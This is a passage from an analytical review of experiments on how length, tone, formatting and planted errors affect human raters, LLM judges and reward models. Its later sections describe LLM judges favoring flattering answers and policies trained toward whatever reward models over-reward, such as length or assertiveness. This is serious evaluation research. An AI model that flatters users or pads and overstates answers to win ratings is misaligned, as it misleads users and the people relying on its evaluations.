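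In the same data, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in both long and short answers. This might be expected for long answers, which contain more claims, but it is odd for short ones. The short answers may have been less accurate, or raters may have marked errors in them because they disliked them overall, as they seem to have done with the misplaced answers.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for the response length that best helps people catch errors. They gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from a critical-thinking test, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion written by GPT-5 in August 2025. One item asked whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies assumes anything about democracies in the past. The participants judged whether each response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and the researchers made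 the other seven incorrect by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning.

The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length after collecting them. This table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
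| Correct responses | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may work best, giving enough detail to engage readers without overwhelming them. But the peak at medium length depends on only seven wrong responses, two or three for each of the three lengths, and each response had just one length. If the medium group happened to include an error that was easy to spot, the same peak would appear even if length had no effect.

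To see how easily this could happen, suppose the share of people who catch an error varies from one error to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If there are *k* errors at each length, the difference between two lengths has a standard error of

20 × √(2/*k*) points

With two errors per length, the standard error is 20 points, before counting any variation among participants. A 30-point difference, like the one between short and medium responses, wouldn't be unusual even if length had no effect. Recruiting more people to judge the same seven errors wouldn't reduce the standard error to 5 points, which would take 32 errors at each length.

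The researchers' statistical model allows some items to be harder than others, and they argue that this keeps differences in difficulty from distorting the effect of length. The model can widen the ranges to reflect those differences. But each error appeared at only one length, so the model can't show whether people caught it because of the response's length or because it was obvious.

The errors were also unusual, because each wrong response contained sound reasoning followed by the opposite conclusion, much like the contradictory explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Some participants noticed the contradiction. It might be easier to see in a medium-length response, because a short one contains little reasoning to compare with the conclusion and a long one puts more text between them. That advantage might not extend to other errors, such as a wrong date or an invented name.

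Friedman and colleagues recommend that future researchers write responses that give the same information in about 50, 100 and 150 words. If researchers also rotated the three lengths among participants, as Steyvers and colleagues did, participants would between them judge every error at every length, and an unusually obvious error would raise the averages for all three lengths equally.

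## Does a longer answer with errors beat a shorter correct one?

It probably does with crowdworkers. When Wu and Aji had people choose between answers that differed in length and correctness, crowdworkers favored a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one. More highly educated raters favored the short correct answer in that case, but they seem to have preferred the long one when it had only one minor error.

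### Twelve kinds of answer

Wu and Aji took 40 questions that required no special expertise from a public set of 80, leaving out math, coding, estimation, role-play and creative writing. For each question, GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer, each in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. One kind was correct, three had factual errors (one minor error, about three minor ones, or about three major ones), and two imitated someone learning English, one with spelling mistakes and the other with grammar mistakes.

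For example, one question asked for the best ways to deal with stress. The correct answer recommended exercise, sleep, meditation and support from friends or a professional. An answer with minor errors suggested running a marathon and sleeping for ten hours, and named a meditation guide, John Zen, who doesn't exist. An answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

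Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairs. Comparing each pair on 40 questions, in both left-right orders, gives 5,280 comparisons. The 377 US crowdworkers made all of them, about 14 each. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200, ten each. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but didn't have to be specialists in the topic. They took about two minutes per comparison, while crowdworkers could submit after 20 seconds.

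### From choices to Elo ratings

Wu and Aji treated each kind of answer as a player and gave it an Elo rating, a score first used for chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve on a different scale, with 174 Elo points equal to one unit of strength. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so an expected score of 60% over 100 comparisons could mean 60 wins and 40 losses, or 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses.

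Every kind of answer started with a rating of 1000. After each comparison, its rating changed by 32 × (actual score − expected score). If the two ratings were equal, the winner gained 16 points and the loser lost 16. A winner rated 100 points below its opponent gained about 20. These ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so Wu and Aji averaged the results of 10,000 random orders.

| Kind of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
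|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd raters scored every kind of long answer above every kind of short one. The lowest-rated kind of long answer scored 1015 and the highest-rated kind of short answer scored 1002, so an answer's length predicted its rating better than its accuracy did.

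The next table converts the ratings into the expected score of a long answer with errors against a short correct one.

| Errors in the long answer | Crowd: gap | Crowd: expected score | Experts: gap | Experts: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | +104 | 65% | +108 | 65% |
| Several minor | +62 | 59% | −5 | 49% |
| Several major | +55 | 58% | −137 | 31% |

If all the judgements are independent, the crowd's percentages have a margin of error of about 4 points and the experts' about 15. The crowd's preference for the long answer, even when it contains several major errors, is therefore hard to attribute to chance. So is the experts' preference for the short correct answer over the one with major errors. But the experts' apparent preference for a long answer with one minor error could be due to chance.

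### What length costs and what errors cost

In each case, the gap between the two answers is the points lost by shortening minus the points lost by adding errors. With the crowd, halving the length of the long correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, and adding several major errors lowered it by 66, so the long wrong answer finished 55 points ahead of the short correct one. The next table shows the effect of each change on the long correct answer's rating, with GPT-4's judgements from 2023 as a contrast.

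| Change to the long correct answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 | 269 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 |

Crowdworkers and experts penalized shortness about equally, but the experts penalized major errors four times as heavily. The crowdworkers made little distinction between minor and major errors. On these figures, changing an answer's error from an invented meditation guide to ten cups of coffee a day would lower its crowdworker rating by only 7 more points.

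Careless clicking can't explain the crowd's result. If some crowdworkers chose at random, all the gaps would shrink, which may be one reason the crowd's ratings are so close together. But random choices pull an expected score toward 50%, not past it. They also shrink the effects of errors and shortness by about the same proportion, yet major errors lowered scores about half as much as shortness did with the crowd and twice as much with the experts.

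The crowd penalized errors in long answers at least as much as in short ones, so length doesn't seem to have helped by hiding the errors. On average, the three kinds of factual error lowered the crowd's rating by 47 points for a long answer and 6 for a short one. They lowered the experts' rating by 144 points for a long answer and 139 for a short one. For the crowd, the extra length more than made up for the penalty.

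The crowd's figure of 6 points looks odd because the short correct answer scored 32 points lower than the short answer with one minor error. An invented name or number may have made the short answer with the error seem more detailed, or the short correct answer's rating of 970 may be a little low by chance. If its true rating were 1002, the same as the short answer with one minor error, the long answer with several major errors would still lead by 23 points, with an expected score of 53%.

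Wu and Aji's summary that judges preferred factual errors to shortness or bad grammar is too general. The experts rated long answers with several factual errors, minor or major, well below long answers with grammatical mistakes. The crowd rated answers with several major errors only 10 points above those with grammatical mistakes, a difference that could easily be chance.

The experts appear to have been more biased toward length than the crowd. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered the rating by 154 points with the experts and 93 with the crowd. The paper nonetheless concludes that experts were the least biased toward length, because the longer answer won only 52% of the experts' comparisons that didn't end in a tie, compared with 57% of the crowd's.

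Part of the reason may be that these percentages seem to cover all 66 pairs, including 30 whose answers had the same target length and differed by perhaps a few words. If the longer answer won half of those 30 pairs, the crowd's ratings would imply that it won about 58% of all pairs, close to the reported figure. The experts' ratings would imply about 63%, and it isn't clear why the reported figure is so much lower. Perhaps answers with errors often ran slightly longer than correct answers with the same target length.

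### How much weight the ratings can bear

An expected score counts a tie as half a win, so it is higher than the share of people who chose that answer. Crowdworkers declared a tie in 9% of all comparisons and experts in 20%. If those rates also held when the long answer with several major errors was compared with the short correct one, the crowd's 58% would mean that the long answer won 53% of the time and lost 38%, and the experts' 31% would mean that it won 21% and lost 59%.

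Each rating also depends on results against all the other kinds of answer. The crowd compared each pair 80 times, so a direct win rate for these two would have been informative, though uncertain by about 10 points either way. The experts averaged only about three comparisons per pair, so their 31% comes almost entirely from how these two kinds of answer did against the other ten. That is reasonable if raters judge every pair by the same standard, but they may not. A rater might miss a false detail when comparing a long answer with a short one, but notice it when two long answers contradict each other.

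Another problem is that each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons. Wu and Aji defend the size of the sample by citing the US Chess Federation's view that 25 games are enough to assess a player. However, the Elo rating starts from 1000 and needs time to move. When two ratings are close, each comparison closes about 4.6% of the remaining distance to the rating's eventual level. After 33 comparisons, the share left is

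(1 − 0.046)^33 ≈ 0.21

The experts' ratings therefore probably understate their preferences by about a fifth. Correcting for this would lower the expected score of a long answer with major errors from 31% to about 27%, and raise that of a long answer with one minor error from 65% to about 69%. The crowd's ratings don't have this problem, since each kind of answer appeared in 880 comparisons.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated sets of 1,000 comparisons between language models with known chances of winning. When two models were nearly equal, their Elo ratings depended heavily on the order of the comparisons. Averaging over at least 100 orders made the ratings much more stable, but this solves only one of the problems with Elo ratings.

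But reordering the results can't remove the luck in them. In one of their simulations, model B had a 51% chance of beating model C, yet C came out about 19 points ahead after averaging over 100 orders. The standard errors of about half a point don't reflect this luck, because they measure only variation between orders. A gap as small as the crowd's 17 points between a correct long answer and one with a minor error may therefore mean very little.

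The answers also differed in more than length and accuracy. GPT-4 wrote each one from scratch, so their content varied. For example, the correct answer about stress recommends a support network, which the ones with errors don't mention. The short answers also had room for less information, and Wu and Aji acknowledge that the judging criteria included level of detail, so some preference for length was to be expected.

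Many of the questions also asked for advice or opinions, or about imaginary situations, where a false statement may do little damage to the rest of the answer. A person who wants ideas for reducing stress may have little reason to care whether John Zen exists. The crowd might have penalized errors more if the questions had been about the dose of a medicine, but we can't tell from this experiment.

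### Asking about accuracy on its own

Wu and Aji had judges choose separately which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which had better language. If people prefer a long wrong answer because they care about detail more than truth, that preference should disappear when they judge accuracy alone. This table gives the expected score of the long answer with several major errors against the short correct one, based on the ratings calculated for each quality.

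| Question | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 58% | 31% | 21% |
| Which is more accurate? | 60% | 39% | 11% |
| Which is more helpful? | 58% | 55% | 38% |
| Which has better language? | 52% | 42% | 24% |

Crowdworkers rated the long answer with several major errors as more accurate than the short correct one. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its accuracy rating by 93 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only about 26. Wu and Aji point out that crowdworkers rated short correct answers and short answers with several major errors almost equally accurate, at 963 and 955. So crowdworkers preferred long wrong answers overall, but not just because they valued detail over truth. They apparently hadn't noticed most of the errors, and asking them specifically about accuracy couldn't make up for knowledge they didn't have.

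GPT-4 did much better when asked only about accuracy. Halving an answer's length then lowered its score by only 42 points, while several major errors lowered it by 406, and the short correct answer ranked above every answer with a factual error. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations of its overall judgements and found that it sometimes chose an answer with several major errors over a short correct one even after identifying the errors. GPT-4 could often identify falsehoods but gave too much weight to detail, and asking about accuracy separately took detail out of the judgement.

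The improvement depended on asking GPT-4 about each of the three qualities separately. When it rated all three in response to a single prompt, it again scored a long answer with one minor error as more accurate than the short correct answer (1221 compared with 1146). Perhaps its rating of one quality influenced its ratings of the others, much as people's general impressions seemed to affect how they marked errors in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues.

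The experts' ratings fell in between. They judged the short correct answer more accurate than the long one with major errors, but rated it about the same as a long answer with several minor errors (1040 and 1044). They also rated the long correct answer 140 points higher for accuracy than the short correct one, although neither contained an error and the form let them mark two answers as equally accurate. They may have counted completeness as part of accuracy. They found the long answer with major errors slightly more helpful than the short correct one, so they seem to have preferred the short one overall because accuracy was important to them.

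Wu and Aji advise in one heading to stop using crowdworkers altogether, which goes further than their results support. The crowdworkers they tested were given no evidence and were not required to look for any. In a later experiment by Nahar and colleagues, searching the web helped crowdworkers considerably. Experts with two minutes per comparison may have done better partly because they took more care, which researchers could also ask of crowdworkers.

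### Newer evidence on length and errors

The later experiment by Friedman and colleagues allows a rough version of the same comparison, though it measured whether people accepted an answer as correct rather than which answer they preferred. Participants accepted an estimated 69% of GPT-5's long wrong responses, compared with 72% of its short correct ones. Both estimates are too uncertain to show which kind participants accepted more often.

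Records of real preferences can't fill this gap. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of pairwise choices between answers to clinical cases, reports that the winning answers were systematically longer, even when they weren't better on the qualities that matter for patient safety. But the study didn't vary length independently, so the winners may have had other advantages.

Some newer automatic judges still tend to favor longer answers, as GPT-4 did in 2023. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded 50 answers with filler that added no new facts, and three of the language models it tested as judges tended to favor the padded versions. The same models chose a complete answer over a cut-off one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they responded to real content as well as padding.

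Preference models can also react to length in opposite ways. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five preference models chose a correct solution to a school math problem over an incorrect one. A language model produced the verbose solutions by rewriting the originals at two or three times their length. One preference model, based on the older DeBERTa architecture, chose the correct solution 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was verbose (56% to 71%). Math problems have definite answers, so these results may not carry over to the open-ended questions that Wu and Aji used.

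The voting site Arena now measures accuracy separately from preference, without asking voters to judge accuracy. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (July 2026) explains that the site extracts claims from answers and has several verifiers check each one against credible online sources. Users can choose a ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25% and people's preferences 75%. Arena doesn't give factuality a weight of 100% because a model could then avoid errors by saying almost nothing.

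Wu and Aji's ratings give a sense of what a 25% weight could do. If the combined score is a simple weighted average, a long wrong answer with a 55-point lead in preference would lose that lead once its factuality rating was more than

(0.75 × 55) / 0.25 = 165 points

below that of the short correct answer. GPT-4's separate accuracy ratings put it 364 points below, enough to reverse the ranking. The experts' accuracy ratings put it only 77 points below, so on their judgement the long answer would stay ahead.

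## Do the ratings show a bias or a sound judgement of quality?

Crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors as more accurate than short correct ones. They may have been following a sensible habit. People with little time and no means of checking have to rely on cues such as length and confidence. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, and a source that sounds sure often knows more than one that doesn't. The habit misleads them when an experimenter removes the usual link between style and quality. The ratings could also reflect a liking for style that has nothing to do with quality.

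### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that 80% of a model's assertive answers are correct, but only 60% of its hedged ones. A rater who can't check anything compares one of each and picks the assertive answer. If exactly one of the two is correct, the chance that the rater picked it is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

Guessing would succeed half the time, so going by tone makes sense here. With real models, whether it makes sense depends on how well tone tracks correctness. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the phrasing matched the model's own probabilities. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the model's estimates were poor, and hedges based on them led people to reject correct moves. Among the answers that Hosking and colleagues collected, the assertive ones contained, if anything, more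 errors than the cautious ones. Going by tone can be sound with one model and harmful with another, and raters often don't know which model they are judging.

Holding the content fixed doesn't settle whether the ratings show a bias or a sound judgement of quality. When an experimenter assigns tone at random, tone is no longer a clue to quality, but the raters don't know that and will keep using it as one. The table shows what we'd expect from three kinds of rater, where "style" means an assertive tone or extra length.

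| Rater | Same content, different style | Planted error, no way to check | Planted error, truth known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges content alone | No preference | Style makes no difference | Style makes no difference |
| Uses style as a clue to quality | Prefers the assertive or longer version | Style can lift a wrong answer above a correct one | Style no longer hides the error |
| Likes the style itself | Prefers the assertive or longer version | Style can lift a wrong answer above a correct one | Style can still lift the wrong answer |

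Raters who use style as a clue to quality differ from raters who simply like it only in the last column, for which there is little evidence. In the experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, participants mostly chose a response they knew was false, but the alternative didn't answer the question. In the search experiment by Nahar and colleagues, evidence widened the gap between true and false answers, so people use the truth when they can find it, but the experiment didn't vary style.

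The choice of comparison matters just as much for length. Raters who prefer a complete answer to one that breaks off halfway may like longer answers or may care about completeness. *Judging the Judges* points out that only a liking for longer answers predicts a preference for padded ones.

Raters can be unbiased without ignoring length altogether. *One Bias After Another* requires only that length make no difference to a preference model's score when correctness is the same. This standard suits school math, where a correct solution can be brief or wordy. It is too strict for a question about dealing with stress, because two entirely correct answers can differ in how useful their advice is.

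### Why matched answers don't quite match

Testing these predictions requires versions of an answer that differ only in style, but all the usual ways of producing them also change something else. Telling a model to sound cautious can change which facts it gives, and Wu and Aji's 50-word answers left out information that their 100-word answers contained.

Hedging can also change the claim. If a drug turns out not to cause headaches, "the drug causes headaches" was false, but "the drug may cause headaches" may have been a fair summary of the evidence. A rater who penalizes the hedged sentence less is being reasonable. Adding "I'm not sure, but" to the start of the unhedged sentence comes closer to changing only the tone, since the claim stays the same.

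*From 'May' to 'Is'* shows that a model often changes how certain a claim sounds when it rewrites a fixed text, so this method is less safe than it seems. The researchers used 240 pairs, each containing a scientific finding and a model's rewrite of it, either as a paraphrase or in newspaper style. Each of the 129 participants judged which text sounded more certain in 20 pairs, without knowing which was the original, so each pair received about 11 judgements. The participants often disagreed, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25.

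The researchers then tested whether GPT-5.4 mini could replace human judges. Its judgements had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the participants' average, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant, so they used it to judge many more rewrites. The rates below come from the model's judgements.

Five models paraphrased 397 findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of each model's paraphrases changed the certainty of the finding. Across paraphrases and news versions, three of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two did both about equally often. Hedged sentences were most affected, and four of the five models raised the certainty of at least half of the least certain ones. Some of these changes are probably noise, because in a preliminary test GPT-5.4 mini labelled 13 of 100 pairs as different in certainty when they were supposed to be equal.

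Instructions to keep the certainty unchanged, preserve the meaning and add nothing unsupported reduced the average share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but that does little to help an experimenter who needs each pair to match.

A model asked to make a hedged answer longer or more technical may also make it sound more confident, in which case part of the apparent effect of length or jargon would be an effect of tone. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues propose may not fix this. One version still gets an extra pass through the model, so a change that builds up with each pass doesn't cancel out. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the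 first pass, so double rewriting should work better there.

### When the better answer is also the longer one

Sometimes researchers vary quality on purpose and length changes too. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge documents for 30 legal tasks, such as summarizing a contract's restrictions for a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions set how much depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance to aim for. The lawyers made 1,530 pairwise choices between levels.

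In 99.3% of these pairs, the higher-level document was also longer. An excellent document was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, so they didn't always pick the longer document, but they may have given length a good deal of weight. They took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, even though half the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more.

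The lawyers chose the higher level only slightly more often in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in length (65.7%) than in the quarter with the smallest (64.0%). If length alone drove their choices, we might expect the size of the gap to matter more. Perhaps they were responding to quality, or perhaps they noticed which document was longer and didn't care by how much.

Yang and colleagues then reversed which document was longer. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the lower-level one, as much longer than the excellent document as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate one would have about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers came back and made 300 choices, each on a new version of a pair they had judged before.

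| Excellent document compared with | Choices | Chose excellent, original lengths | Chose excellent, lengths reversed | Drop in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6–46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3–33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3–41.1) |

Yang and colleagues use a simple model to interpret the drop. Let *L* be the advantage of being longer and *Q* the advantage of everything else about the excellent document, both in percentage points. If reversing the lengths turns *L* from a gain into an equal loss and leaves *Q* alone, then

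50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point lead would be associated with length. With only 12 lawyers, that share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

The researchers warn that this isn't an estimate of length bias, because the longer documents may contain more useful analysis and rewriting them may have changed their quality in other ways. We can put this warning into the model. Suppose the new lower-level documents gained *g* points through better content. The drop of 26.7 points then equals 2*L* + *g*, so

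*L* = (26.7 − *g*) / 2

If better content was worth 10 points, *L* falls from 13.3 to about 8.3. If it was worth 26.7 points, *L* is zero and the lawyers had no bias toward length. That would require the new documents to be slightly better on average than the excellent ones, although the model was instructed to make them worse. If the model added padding that made the documents worse, *g* is negative and the bias is larger than 13.3.

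The longer documents could really have been better, since the excellent ones don't seem to have been much better than the others to begin with. The lawyers also scored documents against expert-written checklists for each task, and the higher-level document came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Either the checklists missed much of what makes a legal document good, or the lawyers' choices between whole documents depended heavily on length. Yang and colleagues consider both possible. A further test could have the model rewrite the lower-level documents at their original length to see how much rewriting alone changes the lawyers' choices.

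### What a statistical adjustment removes

Voting sites can't reverse the lengths of answers that people have already judged, and adjusting the rankings for style can't tell a bias from a fair reward for quality. Suppose an answer is longer than its rival by *x*, and that voters give it *ax* points of credit for the useful content this adds and *bx* points for sheer length. The votes then reflect

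*ax* + *bx* = (*a* + *b*)*x*

A formula fitted to these votes can estimate only the sum *a* + *b*. In the French votes, extra length went with 8.3% higher odds. That increase could come entirely from useful content, entirely from bias, or from both at about 4% each, and the data would look the same. Adjusting for length removes the whole increase in every case.

Whether to adjust the ratings makes a big difference to the rankings. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. In July 2026, the site's own adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on its live ranking and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. People who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model will find the adjusted ranking more believable, but their opinion doesn't come from the votes. The researchers also couldn't match either model to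 their main external measure of capability.

Three checks within the voting data could not show whether the ratings reflect bias or sound judgement. Models that used more formatting had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which we'd expect both if formatting sways voters and if better models organize their answers better. Bold type was associated with a larger gain among low-rated models than among high-rated ones, but the same votes determined which models were low-rated. Models that used more formatting also lost more from the adjustment (a correlation of −0.98), which only confirms that the adjustment worked as intended.

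If the rewards for style were pure bias, removing them should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of capability. With the full adjustment, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, fell from 0.717 to 0.635, though the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no real change. This doesn't prove that the style was worth rewarding, because tests of math and coding don't measure how clearly a model explains a recipe.

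Two patterns in the votes fit the idea that people use style as a clue to quality or value the detail that comes with length. Bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single question, but only 3.1% when they had asked more than one and so had more to judge by. Extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones, as we'd expect if the first few details are the most useful. But people chose whether to keep asking questions, and a liking for length could also weaken as answers get longer.

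A correlation between length and score can be misleading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that when language models graded exam answers, longer answers to the same question tended to get higher scores. Yet one model family's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's and scored about the same overall. Within a question, the longer answers probably covered more of the points that earned marks. The graders usually had an official answer to compare with, which human raters in most of the experiments did not.

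Only formatting can be changed without touching the content, because removing bold type leaves every word in place. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that voting sites remove formatting at random. Tone and length are harder to separate from content.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could start with a list of claims for each question instead of a finished answer. Independent checkers would verify every claim before anyone turned the list into prose, so tone couldn't influence the checkers. The researchers would then replace one true claim with a false one in half the versions.

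Each answer would need three lengths, because with only one long version, we couldn't tell whether raters valued its detail or its length. The short version would state the basic claims, the padded one would state the same claims in more words, and the detailed one would add further checked claims. Each would be written in an assertive and a hedged tone, with and without a planted error, making 12 versions of every answer. Each rater would see only one version per question.

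Small edits are the safest way to change the tone. When the researchers behind *From 'May' to 'Is'* needed sentences that differed only in certainty, their models typically changed two to four words. A manipulation check would still have to confirm that the padded version doesn't sound more certain than the short one. Since people agree so little about certainty, this takes several raters per pair. If one person's judgement has a reliability of 0.25, the average of *k* people has a reliability of

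0.25*k* / (1 + 0.25(*k* − 1))

which is 0.50 for three raters and 0.79 for 11.

Half the raters would see the checkers' verdict on each claim. If assertive wording or padding raises ratings only among raters who don't see the verdicts, people are using style as a clue to accuracy, and making answers easier to check should solve most of the problem. If it raises ratings just as much among raters who know which claims are false, they like the style itself. If only the detailed version gets higher ratings, people are rewarding content.

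Suppose the researchers use 100 questions and collect five ratings of each version from raters without the verdicts, or 6,000 ratings in total. To compare assertive wrong answers with hedged correct ones, they can average over the three lengths, which gives 15 ratings on each side per question. If ratings of the same version have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the true difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is

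√(0.5²/100 + 2/(100 × 15)) ≈ 0.06 points

The experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Doubling the number of raters would lower this only to 0.16, while spreading the original 6,000 ratings over 200 questions would lower it to 0.14. The group with the verdicts would need another 6,000 ratings, making the full experiment a little more than twice the size of Wu and Aji's crowdworker experiment.

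## Do models trained on such ratings exaggerate what raters reward?

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model trained on their choices. Suppose an assertive and a hedged answer are equally good, and raters pick the assertive one 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a preference model that learns this tilt exactly scores the assertive answer higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

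Developers then train the language model to score highly without straying too far from how it wrote before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where this training ends up if it reaches its optimum:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behavior. If the model used to write both answers equally often and β is 0.05, the assertive answer becomes e^(0.20/0.05) ≈ 55 times as likely as the hedged one, so the model writes it 98% of the time. With a β of 0.2, the model would write the assertive answer 73% of the time.

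All this can happen even if the preference model copies the raters' preferences perfectly, which it may not do. Length and technical vocabulary are much easier to detect than a false date. If raters preferred longer answers in the training data because those answers were more complete, the model may learn to reward length itself and reward padding just as much.

### People and preference models on the same pairs

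Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by showing the same matched answers to people and to preference models. They had GPT-4o write 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, using the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues proposed. The features were length, jargon, list formatting, flattery (agreeing with users and validating their views) and vagueness (many broad statements instead of a few specific ones).

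The researchers took the questions for testing length, jargon and lists from Chatbot Arena. To test flattery, they used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. To test vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers from the US and UK, who had to explain every choice, judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They then gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on the same collection of 80,000 pairs.

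| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Less often than people |
| List formatting | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |

The human figures correspond to 30 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 91 for jargon, excluding ties and split votes. The gap between people and reward models is 26 percentage points for length and 27 for jargon. If the two are treated as separate samples of those sizes, the 95% ranges are about 12 to 41 points for length and 13 to 40 for jargon, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

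People rejected the longer version two times out of three and the version with jargon four times out of five. The reward models scored the longer version higher and showed roughly no preference on jargon, so they weren't exaggerating a preference these raters had.

This doesn't contradict the crowdworkers' preference for long answers in Wu and Aji's experiment, because the longer answers there had room for more information, while here the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. The jargon result is harder to reconcile with Hosking and colleagues' finding that expert language scored slightly above the baseline. Perhaps jargon is more irritating when a plain version of the same answer is right next to it.

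Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often a reward model's choice differed from the human majority's. For jargon, this happened on more than half the pairs. If the reward models' choices had been completely unrelated to people's, the percentages in the table would imply disagreement on

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 49%

of pairs. The reward models were therefore no better than a coin at predicting what people would choose. A rule that always rejected the jargon would have disagreed with people only 21% of the time.

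The vagueness result may be partly about formatting. In the paper's example, the specific answer is written as prose and the vague one as a long bulleted list. Reward models that choose lists 89.5% of the time could easily choose the vague one just because it is a list.

### Where the preference models' tastes come from

The researchers looked for the source in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a human preference. When only one was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time.

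For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is below the 54.4% in their training data, so they didn't amplify the preference for it. People judged jargon differently when it was the only thing that varied, perhaps because in ordinary data the answer with technical terms is also the more knowledgeable one. The models and people differed more on length. In the matched pairs, extra length had a correlation of 0.67 with the models' choices and −0.09 with people's.

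Language models used as judges had some of the same problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs per feature. For the jargon and list features, they also added some arena data. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% ranges.

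| Feature | Chose the version with more of it | Disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

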